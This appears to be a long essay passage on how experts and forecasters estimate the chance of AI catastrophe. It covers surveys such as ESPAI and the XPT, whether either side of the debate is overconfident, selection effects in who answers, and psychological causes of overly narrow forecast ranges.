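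The doctors no longer have that excuse once they share their estimates. Of the 100 patients whom Anna put at 1% and Boris at 25%, two are ill, so both doctors should now say 2%. They don't need to share their test results, because Boris can infer from Anna's 1% that her blood test was reassuring, and she can likewise infer something about his test from his 25%.

### Aumann's theorem and the premise that fails

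The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a general version of this in 1976. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states that rational people must have the same current probabilities if they started with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

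The 22 participants did disagree, so at least one condition must have failed. After two months of discussion, they knew each other's numbers well enough and understood the arguments behind them. That leaves the conditions about rationality and starting probabilities. Karger and colleagues doubt that the XPT's participants were fully rational, and the same doubt applies here. But the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly and the concerned group's comparison with extinct species seem to reflect different starting probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse* also singles out identical starting probabilities as a problematic assumption in real disagreements.

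This clears the participants of overconfidence if the same evidence can justify more than one credence, as some philosophers believe, because two people could then disagree forever without either being wrong. If the evidence supports only one credence, the rule that applied to the wording experiments applies here too. The two groups' final medians differ by a factor of 167, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 (the square root of 167) or more.

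Even someone who accepts that people have different starting points should ask why her own is better. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% sees a 10% chance that the concerned group's way of thinking, and so its 20% estimate, is right. Her weighted average would be 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. For her overall estimate to be 0.12%, she must give the concerned group less than a 0.6% chance of being right. A concerned participant who sees a 10% chance that the sceptics are right would drop only from 20% to about 18%.

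Being more than 99% sure that another group is wrong can be reasonable, as it is with astrologers, but it is a strong claim to make about people whom the organisers chose for their knowledge and whose arguments the sceptics could summarise accurately. Many participants in both groups said that their long-range forecasts were very uncertain, and one called hers a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Someone who considers her forecast a rough guess should usually revise it substantially when a well-informed person gives one two hundred times as high. The sceptics had already seen higher estimates in the XPT, so they may have made this adjustment before the project began. If so, their 0.1% already reflected a judgment that the people who gave those estimates were almost certainly wrong.

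### Two calibrated forecasters must have the same average

Disagreement proves more when it covers many questions. Anna gave 1% to 400 of the 800 patients and 25% to the other 400, so her forecasts add up to 4 + 100 = 104 expected cases. Boris's forecasts must also add up to 104, because 104 patients are ill and a calibrated forecaster's probabilities add up to the number of events that happen.

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the forecast. If the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens in a share p of the cases where she forecasts p, so averaging over all her forecasts gives E[p] = E[Y]. E[Y] is how often the event happens, which doesn't depend on who is forecasting or what she knows.

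Suppose a third doctor, Clara, has a secret test and always gives a chance five percentage points higher than Anna's. Her forecasts of 6% and 30% imply 24 + 120 = 144 cases, but only 104 patients are ill, so she is miscalibrated. An informative test would raise her forecast for some patients and lower it for others. Private knowledge can therefore explain differences that go both ways, but not a difference that always goes the same way. Even without knowing how many patients were ill, we could tell that Anna and Clara can't both be calibrated.

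Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts in the XPT gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, although the difference was largest for AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about the others. The experts estimated a 20% chance that a disaster from any source would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the superforecasters estimated 9%.

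If the experts' higher estimates came only from special knowledge of AI, we wouldn't expect their estimates for nuclear war to be higher too. Special knowledge of nuclear weapons should sometimes lower estimates. A gap in the same direction for every danger looks more like a general tendency to give high or low estimates for disasters. Two groups that differ in this tendency can't both be calibrated about disasters.

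### What the argument cannot settle

The doctors had 800 unrelated patients, while the XPT covered only a handful of dangers, which may have a common cause. Karger suggests that the correlation could reflect beliefs about how fragile the world is. Someone with good evidence that governments handle emergencies badly should give higher probabilities for nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Her evidence would then concern a single fact, so the equal-averages rule wouldn't count against her, just as one patient's result doesn't count against Anna. The argument is conclusive only for a large set of questions that aren't linked in this way.

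The rule also applies to average forecasts, but the published comparisons mostly use medians. Two groups of calibrated forecasters can have different medians if their forecasts are skewed, as forecasts of disaster nearly always are. With the individual forecasts, anyone could make a proper comparison by averaging each person's answers over all the dangers.

The outcome will not settle which group gave the better estimate. A century without a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 9% over the experts' 20% by a factor of only about 1.14. A century with such a disaster would favour the experts' estimate by a factor of about 2.2.

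Disagreement is also smallest on the questions that resolve soonest. In the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those indicators do little to distinguish the two groups. Disagreement can therefore show that somebody is miscalibrated but not who, and both groups could be.

A better test would use many unrelated disasters with short deadlines, such as dam failures, bank collapses, coups and large epidemics in particular countries. Suppose that people who worry about AI give these disasters an average chance of 4% and sceptics give them 1%. Out of a hundred possible disasters, the worried group would expect four to happen and the sceptics one. If none of 74 unrelated disasters happened, the worried group's forecasts would have implied less than a 5% chance of that result. The test would show whose forecasts of disasters are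 generally too high or too low, but not whether that group is also wrong about AI.

### Do researchers know how contested their views are?

People can take disagreement into account only if they know about it. When AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents how much they think they disagree with their peers, 44% answered "Not much". Most respondents therefore recognised that they disagree more than that.

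The 44% could be right about themselves, since people near the middle of a divided group don't disagree much with its typical member. Suppose that on catastrophe, "not much" means within a factor of two of the 10% median, or between 5% and 20%. Given the quartiles, at most half of the researchers can be in that range, so a share of 44% is possible only if nearly all of the middle half are in it.

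The answer also depends on whom a respondent considers her peers. In Field's survey, safety researchers were far more worried than academics. A safety researcher who compares herself with her colleagues could correctly report little disagreement, even if her views differ greatly from those of most of the field.

AI Impacts could check this with data it already has. If the respondents who said "Not much" gave answers close to the median, they were right that their views were similar to their colleagues'. If their answers were as scattered as everyone else's, many of them wrongly believed that their colleagues shared their views, and may have been surer of those views as a result.

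The XPT measured such beliefs more directly, by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. The believers could have checked those forecasts within months, unlike the risk itself. AI Impacts could ask its respondents a similar question, such as what share of researchers put the risk at 25% or higher, and compare their guesses with the actual share, which was a quarter.

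## Is the overconfidence on one side of the debate or on both?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% is 99.99% sure that there won't be one, though the first figure sounds more cautious. If that confidence is justified, she will be wrong in about one such case out of 10,000. People who dismiss the danger can therefore be just as overprecise as people who are sure of disaster.

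Some public figures at both ends of the scale are close to certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.9%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more than 95%. LeCun says less than 0.01%, which leaves the least room for error of the three. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe, since some people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of power.

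Which side makes the bolder claim depends on the probability people start from. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to justify each answer for someone who began at 50% or at 1%. "99 times for" means the evidence is 99 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and "against" means the reverse.

| Person | Stated chance | Evidence needed from 50% | Evidence needed from 1% |
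|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | At least 9,999 times against | At least 101 times against |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% | 9 times against | 11 times for |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50% | None | 99 times for |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | At least 19 times for | At least 1,881 times for |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 999 times for | 98,901 times for |

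For someone who starts at 50%, LeCun makes the boldest claim in the table. Someone who starts at 1%, perhaps because most predicted disasters never happen, will find Yampolskiy's claim much bolder than LeCun's, and LeCun's about as bold as Karnofsky's 50%. So 50% is a modest answer only for people who had no good reason to start lower.

### Answers of exactly zero

An answer of exactly 0% differs from a tiny probability because no evidence can change it. Evidence that is a million times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't would raise a credence of 0.01% to about 99%, but it would not change a credence of zero. Few people who answer 0% can mean this literally. Most are probably rounding, and their true answers could be anything from 0.4% to one in a billion.

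The zero probabilities in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues are harder to excuse. Of the 373 researchers who answered ESPAI's question about how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be, 11% (about 41 people) assigned all their probability to the two good outcomes and none to "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Zhang and colleagues write that this could illustrate some overconfidence about the benefits of HLMI.

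These 41 people gave 0% to three outcomes to which the average respondent gave 41% in total (18% for neutral, 16% for bad and 7% for extremely bad). They can't have meant that HLMI will never arrive, because the question was conditional on its arrival. Even if they rounded each answer down from almost half a percent, they were still more than 98% sure that machines able to do nearly all human work would turn out well for humanity.

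The form may have produced some of these zeros, though. It accepted only answers that added up to 100%, so some people may have split 100% between the two good outcomes and stopped there, without considering whether a bad outcome was possible. A fair comparison would also count the people who gave 100% to bad outcomes, since they would have made the same mistake in the other direction.

ESPAI's published percentiles give a rough idea of how many respondents answered zero. The middle 90% of answers to the main 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%, so about 5% or more of respondents gave 0% or a number that rounds to it. In the latest round the lower quartile was 1%, so at most a quarter answered less than that. If the two rounds were similar, between one in twenty and one in four researchers answered zero. At most about 5% answered above 70% in 2023, so near-certainty of survival was much more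 common among these researchers than near-certainty of disaster.

Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers would be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. She adds that this hardly affects the survey's results, which is true of the averages. If a tenth of respondents typed 0% and meant 0.1%, correcting their answers would raise the mean by only 0.01 percentage points. But whether those respondents were overprecise depends heavily on whether they meant 0.4% or one in a billion, and both round to 0%.

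Rounding is a weaker explanation for answers of 0% in the XPT, because participants could enter very small numbers and many did. Seven still gave exactly 0% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Among the remaining superforecasters and AI specialists, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The lowest answer in that range amounts to about 99.9999% confidence that AI will not cause extinction, while the highest is still below 50%.

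### How sure are the most worried?

The main evidence of overconfidence among worried people is that the XPT's strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when they won't soon be proved wrong. A simpler explanation also fits the forecasts. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not she is right. Sceptics' long-range forecasts won't be tested any sooner than believers' forecasts, so the lack of feedback could make sceptics overconfident too.

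The results on predicting other people's views seem more damaging. Strong believers overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, and the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped this skill would be an early sign of whose long-range forecasts are reliable.

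However, people with unusual opinions can do badly at this task even if their judgment is as good as everyone else's. Suppose the typical answer is 1%, and everyone's guess of it falls halfway between their own answer and 1%. A sceptic whose own answer is 0.2% will guess 0.6%, an error of 0.4 percentage points. A believer whose answer is 20% will guess 10.5%, an error of 9.5 points. Both assumed to the same degree that others think as they do, but the believer's error is about 24 times as large because her opinion is further from the typical one.

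This could explain the whole result, since most XPT participants gave low numbers. A better test would be whether the most extreme sceptics underestimated the experts' answers as badly as believers overestimated the typical answer. Even if the two sides do differ in skill, people who predict opinions well may not predict disasters well. Language models improved faster than the XPT's participants expected, so an accurate prediction of the majority's forecasts would have been a wrong prediction of AI progress.

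Other evidence suggests that many worried people are not very certain. Among the 22 participants who debated AI risk for eight weeks, no one in the concerned group ended with an estimate above 55%, while at least one sceptic ended at one in a million. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both expect rapid progress, gave 80% intervals of 2027 to 2195 and 2028 to 2165 respectively for the arrival of superintelligence. These intervals don't suggest overconfidence, though they may be too wide or centred on the wrong date.

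A survey at a Harvard University event in March 2026 directly asked a worried audience how sure they were. The event was about the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and took audience questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

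Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. They chose a range for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and rated their confidence in that answer from one ("pure guess") to five ("firm, unchangeable view"). The average probability, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before the event, only 17% said they were very or completely confident, so most of this audience expected a high risk without being sure of the number. Afterwards, 28% did.

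Confidence rose most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for everyone. Nine of these newcomers raised their probability and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. People who raised their probability also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real learning. They may be right, because newcomers have the most to learn, but an hour with one side's advocate would also make people too sure if they gave too little weight to arguments they hadn't heard.

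Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it, and that direction is a reason for suspicion. A rational person can't expect in advance that an event will raise her credence, yet anyone who knew the book's title could have guessed which way the arguments would go. If talks by worried speakers reliably raise people's estimates and talks by sceptics reliably lower them, audiences on both sides react too strongly to whichever speaker they heard last. One event can't establish that, and Kestin and Soares mention that some attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk.

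### Did the more accurate forecasters take a side?

If accurate forecasters mostly gave low probabilities of catastrophe, that would suggest the worried side is overconfident, while high probabilities would suggest the opposite. After the first 38 questions in the XPT had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run dangers. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters did not consistently favour either side.

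The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the middle of a ranking of 100 people and seven places higher. This weakens the argument, often made by sceptics, that we should believe the lower numbers because superforecasters have better records. The result doesn't favour the experts either, although they gave higher probabilities to the AI results that occurred.

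The result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction (2/√169), so a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true one of that size. Luck in the accuracy scores also shrinks the correlation we measure. If r is the true correlation between skill and risk views, and R is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting skill, we expect to measure r × √R. A true correlation of 0.27 would show up as about 0.15 on average if R is 30%, and so would a true correlation of 0.47 if R is 10%.

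Nobody has published R for these questions, but there are signs that it may be low. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. But educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions can detect large differences in skill. There may be too few questions to detect the smaller differences among people who were all fairly good.

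Two opposing relationships may also have cancelled each other out. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. People who give low probabilities to everything unusual would have scored well on those questions and would also tend to give low probabilities of catastrophe. The four AI questions had the opposite effect, since they rewarded people who expected fast progress. Separate correlations for the AI questions and the others would show whether this happened, although the four AI questions reflect little more than one surprise about language models.

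Alexander had named a few forecasters who did unusually well in his own annual contest, including the group Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. One commenter on the tournament's announcement observed that all three gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that three cases are very few and that people who give high estimates themselves are more likely to notice such a pattern.

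### What the 2030 questions could add

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. More questions will reduce the role of luck, but only gradually. If 38 questions give an R of 30%, 76 similar ones would give about 46%. A measured correlation of zero would then still be compatible with a true one of up to 0.22, instead of 0.27. The longer horizon may help more than the extra questions. Participants made these forecasts eight years ahead, so the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether the best medium-range forecasters see more or less danger.

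Some of the 2030 questions can't help to separate the sides because both sides gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, and most of their forecasts of extinction by that year were close to zero.

Superforecasters and experts do disagree about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. Such a question can provide strong evidence only against the people who thought AGI very unlikely. Questions about labour force participation in rich countries and American spending on computer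 research could be more balanced, since forecasts of these could turn out to be much too high or much too low.

### Who ends up in each sample

The way people are selected can also make either side look more or less confident than it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only one person below 10%, although about half of ESPAI's respondents gave less than 10%. Sceptics who think such probabilities are meaningless rarely state one, so the low end of the list consists of sceptics who were sure enough to name a figure. People with extreme views are also more likely to be famous for them.

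Invitations can have a similar effect. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine gave 70% or more.

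| Group | How they came to answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Published at a leading AI venue and accepted an emailed invitation | 5% | 16.2% |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | As above | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Invited to a conference on existential risk | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026, before the talk | Chose to attend an event about a book predicting extinction | 40–60% | 50.5% |

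Differences between the questions may explain part of the gaps. ESPAI's question had no deadline, the conference's had a 2100 deadline, and the Harvard question ruled out most outside interference with AI companies. Several safety leaders also said they thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction below 10%.

A modest amount of selection could explain the leaders' median. A quarter of the researchers in the latest ESPAI gave 25% or more. If such people were only three times as likely as other researchers to be at the conference and answer, they would make up half of the respondents, making the median 25%. The missing low answers require much stronger selection. At least a quarter of ESPAI's respondents gave 1% or less, and if such answers had been equally common at the conference, about 15 of the 59 respondents would have given them. Such selection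 is plausible because people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to build a career around it.

This doesn't show that the leaders are wrong, since people who know most about a danger may work on it for good reasons. But we can't treat their agreement as 59 independent judgments. One critic, who works on AI safety, complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended essays defending those ideas and presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the published results show a wide range of opinion.

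Selection can also favour optimists. People who publish at AI conferences chose a field they presumably think is worthwhile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Kestin and Soares make the related point that choosing a career in AI could lead researchers to underestimate the danger. A researcher who became convinced that her work might kill everyone might leave the field, and ESPAI would then no longer include her.

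### Would the other 85% have answered differently?

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. Besides the evidence that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, Grace offers several reasons to doubt that the result came from worried people being more likely to respond. AI Impacts varied the names and logos on its 2022 invitations, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and the logos had no clear effect on the response rate. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction was not mentioned until the third.

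AI safety researchers were probably more willing to respond, but there were too few of them to change the median much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, and most safety researchers should be in that group. If everyone in that group had given the highest answers, removing them would move the median to roughly the old 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports was also 5%.

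Women were about a third less likely to respond to the survey than the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the survey's median.

These arguments are good, but they don't cover everyone who ignored the invitation. Suppose 40% of respondents gave less than 5%. If researchers with these low estimates were only two-thirds as likely to respond as the others, they would make up half of everyone invited, and the true median would be on the verge of falling below 5%. This difference could arise without any activism, for example if people who find the future of AI dull also tend to think it harmless. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why.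 Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

Grace suggests an experiment that could measure the remaining bias by paying some researchers much more than the usual $50. A larger payment should have the most influence on people who have no interest in the subject. If the better-paid group replied at twice the usual rate and still gave the same median, it would be much harder to argue that mostly worried researchers answer the survey.

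## What makes people too precise, and what else could look the same?

Paying more researchers to answer ESPAI would show whose opinions are missing from it, but not why people who answer surveys often give ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists have several explanations, and each points to a different remedy. Answers can also look overprecise for reasons that have little to do with how sure people are.

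### A few remembered cases

Suppose we ask a researcher how many years AI will need to master a new skill. She remembers five similar skills, which took 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 years, and answers that this one will almost certainly take between 4 and 14. She has described her five cases correctly, but if the new skill is a sixth case of the same kind, it has a one in six chance of being the fastest and a one in six chance of being the slowest, so it will fall outside her range one time in three. She would need to remember 19 cases for the range from fastest to slowest to have a 90% chance of containing the next one.

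*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) sets out the naïve sampling model, in which people accurately describe the cases they remember but treat them as representative of all cases.

The model also explains why overconfidence depends so much on the form of the question. In an earlier paper, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003), Hansson, Juslin and Winman noted that people's probability judgments are often fairly realistic, while the ranges they produce themselves are extremely overconfident. If we had asked our researcher for the chance that the new skill takes more than ten years, she would have said 20%, because one of her five cases did. Another five memories might have led her to say 0% or 40%, but over many such samples her answers would average out to the true share. But the spread of a small sample is smaller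 on average than the spread of all cases, so a range based on the same memories tends to be too narrow. In experiments from 2004, the same three psychologists found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer instead of producing the range.

People seem to gather examples from memory only when someone asks them for an estimate. In four experiments, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that participants sometimes guessed values that, when questioned, they knew were the least likely. This can happen if they average the few examples that come to mind. A researcher who thinks machines will do all human work either by 2040 or after 2120 might say 2080, in the middle of the period she considers least likely. Lindskog and colleagues also concluded that short-term memory limits how many examples people use. That could be why experience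 helps so little, since an expert knows thousands of examples but can keep only a few in mind at once.

Juslin writes in a report on this research that when people don't learn how something turned out, they store the outcome they consider likely as if they had observed it. A researcher who expected a product to fail and never checked may later remember it as a failure. Such memories could make her surer of her view over the decades it takes to settle a forecast of human-level AI, even if she learned nothing in that time.

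Small samples often lead people to underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. If one in ten new technologies caused a disaster, a person who remembered five technologies at random would remember no disasters 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and, relying on that sample, would estimate the chance at 0%.

### Narrow answers are more useful

A wide range is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had participants rank estimates by preference. In one example, people learned that the United Nations had 159 members and compared two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the right answer.

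They described such preferences with a simple formula in which a lower score is better:

score = |t − m|/g + α ln g

Here t is the true value, m the middle of the range, g its width, and α the weight people put on being informative. Lower scores are better. With α = 1, "140 to 150" scores 14/10 + ln 10 = 3.7 and "50 to 300" scores 16/250 + ln 250 = 5.6. The wide range scores better only if α is below about 0.42, so even people who care more about accuracy than about informativeness can prefer the narrow range, which misses the true value.

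If forecasters share these preferences, they may choose a range they would find useful and pay little attention to whether the question asks for 80% or 90% confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that the conflict is worst for people who know little, because they can't give a range that is both informative and probably right. These respondents often gave ranges narrower than their own confidence justified, though some answered "don't know" when they were allowed to.

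Most people who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) know too little to give an interval that is both informative and likely to contain the truth. An honest 80% interval might run from 2030 to 2150, and a researcher may feel silly writing that down. If she writes "2035 to 2060" but privately expects to be wrong half the time, her report would mislead readers even though her beliefs are not overprecise. We could test for this by asking her for ten 80% intervals and then asking how many she expects to contain the truth. An answer of five, rather than eight, would show that she knew they were too narrow.

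### Reasons for a first guess

People also tend to look for reasons why their first guess is right. In a 1980 experiment, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked participants to choose between two answers to each factual question and say how sure they were. Those who wrote down a reason against their choice were better calibrated than those who wrote nothing. Writing down a reason in favour did not help, presumably because people had already thought of such reasons.

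A researcher whose best guess for HLMI is 2045 may similarly think of growing investment and faster chips but never ask what would have to happen for it to arrive in 2029 or 2110. Soll and Klayman modestly reduced overprecision by asking people for each end of the range separately, so that they had to think about why the value might be very low and then why it might be very high.

A simpler theory is that people start at their best guess and don't move far enough away from it. If that were the main cause, asking for the range before the best guess should help. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested this order. The order had no significant overall effect on accuracy in eight of nine tests, and the ranges were no better calibrated. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that changing the question order in AI surveys would achieve little.

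Of these mechanisms, the search for supporting reasons best fits the lack of agreement in the XPT, as its organisers suspected. Reliance on remembered cases can't explain it, because participants could tell one another about cases they had forgotten. A preference for narrow ranges can't explain it either, because the disputed answers were single probabilities.

### How random error imitates overconfidence

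Suppose a forecaster answers 500 yes-or-no questions, and her private credences are perfectly calibrated. Events she thinks are 10% likely happen 10% of the time, and so on. But she makes random errors when she writes down her answers, so some answers end up one step too high or too low. The table shows how often she writes each number.

| Private credence | Questions | Writes 10% | Writes 50% | Writes 90% |
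|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 300 | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a forecaster writes 90% for 140 questions. Of these, 80 have a true chance of 90% and 60 have a true chance of 50%, so about 72 + 30 = 102 of the events happen, or 73%, and she looks overconfident. But of the 100 questions that really have a 90% chance, she writes 90% for 80 and 50% for 20. Her average answer for these is 82%, so she looks underconfident. Both conclusions come from the same answers, and neither is true of her private beliefs.

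Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used this effect in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* to explain why psychologists had reached opposite conclusions. Those who started from the true probability and looked at people's answers found underconfidence, while those who started from the answers and looked at the outcomes found overconfidence.

Random error can also make good ranges look too narrow. If it shifts the middle of someone's honest 80% interval by about one standard deviation, the interval will contain the truth only about 64% of the time.

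Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence as random error use the word for something different from what psychologists originally set out to explain. He also reviews evidence that some overconfidence remains when researchers choose questions fairly, without favouring tricky ones. The cause matters less to someone who only wants to use a forecast. If events our forecaster calls 90% likely happen 73% of the time, we should read her 90% as 73%.

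Random error raises the average estimate of a rare event, because nobody can answer less than zero. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* attributes people's high estimates of rare events partly to such errors. If all ESPAI respondents believed that the risk of catastrophe was 1%, but a fifth of them typed random numbers between 0 and 100, the mean would be about 11%, while the median would still be 1%.

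This kind of error can therefore inflate ESPAI's mean, but it can't plausibly produce the median of 10%. In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If every serious respondent had answered less than that, about 57% of the sample must have typed random numbers, since about one in ten random numbers would fall below 10%. About 43% of all answers would then have been above 25%, but only about a quarter were 25% or higher.

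### Different meanings, little thought, and numbers as signals

Two researchers can agree about the future and still give different probabilities. Suppose both see a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 14% chance that people live comfortably but permanently lose control of their affairs. If only one of them counts the second outcome as "severe disempowerment", that researcher will put its probability at 15% and the other at 1%. People can also give similar answers while imagining different things. The sceptics and the concerned participants who debated AI for eight weeks agreed that AI would very probably surpass humans in nearly all mental work by 2100, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they may have had quite different systems in mind, despite a careful definition. Ambiguity explains less of the disagreement in the XPT, where answers differed enormously even though extinction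 was strictly defined.

Some people may have given a number without much thought. This is more plausible for ESPAI, a short survey, than for the XPT, but it happened in the XPT too. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert took a forecast from Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion got nowhere. A borrowed number can look like a confident belief, and several people borrowing the same number can look like independent agreement. Lack of thought can't be the main cause of the disagreement, though, since the eight-week project barely changed the sceptics' answers.

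People can also use a number to express worry or dismissal. After the public survey in which odds and examples of rare events drastically lowered the answers, Karger's team went back to participants with a new list that left out the rarest events. Several people again chose the lowest number on the list. They may have had no idea how small the risk is, or just wanted to say that it is very small. In either case, neither "one in 30 million" nor the next number up would be a probability they strongly believed.

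Worried people could have a reason to exaggerate. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, someone who believes in a risk of 0.5% might be tempted to say 2%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) predict that people who think a threat is imminent will be the most willing to overstate it and will deny doing so, but they have no data showing that anyone has exaggerated in this way. A better test than asking people would be to randomly tell some respondents that their answers will appear under their names and others that they will stay anonymous. Sceptics could be signalling too, for instance when they answer 0% to show contempt for the question.

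People also don't always act on the probabilities they state. The study of rare events found that immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

No single explanation accounts for all the patterns in forecasts about AI. A "yes" in the table means that the explanation could produce the pattern on its own.

| Explanation | Ranges too narrow | AI progress mostly faster than expected | Same person's answers jump up and down | Answers depend on wording or format | Disagreement survives long debate |
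|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few remembered cases | Yes | Yes, if people remember slower years | Yes, if other cases come to mind | Yes | No |
| Preference for informative ranges | Yes | No | No | Only when people give ranges | No |
| Reasons for a first guess | Yes | No | No, answers should move too little | Yes, if the wording suggests new reasons | Yes |
| Random error | Yes | No | Yes | Only near 0% and 100% | No |
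| Different meanings | Yes, if questions are vague | No | Yes, if people reread the question differently | Yes | Partly |
| Little thought | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number as a signal | No | No | Only if the message changes | Yes | Yes |

### Probabilities for every possible outcome

If people are bad at producing ranges but good at judging ranges they are given, we can ask them only to judge. Haran, Moore and Morewedge developed a method for this in 2010. They divided all possible values into bins, asked participants for the probability of each bin, and calculated a range from the answers. In three experiments, these ranges were considerably less overprecise than the ones people produced directly. The benefit remained when the researchers changed the width of the bins or of the whole scale.

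Suppose our researcher, who wrote "2035 to 2060" as her 80% interval for HLMI, now fills in these bins:

| Arrival of HLMI | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% |
| 2030–2039 | 25% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% |
| 2050–2074 | 20% |
| 2075–2099 | 10% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% |

If we spread each probability evenly within its bin, only about 40% of the total falls between 2035 and 2060. The 80% interval implied by the bins begins around 2032 and does not end before 2100, because she puts 20% on later years.

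However, the bins can influence the answer. Someone with no opinion may spread her probability evenly across them, so dividing the last bin into three would lead her to give more probability to the distant future. Her range would become wider, and more likely to contain the truth, without her having thought any harder. Researchers should therefore give different people different bins and check whether the answers change.

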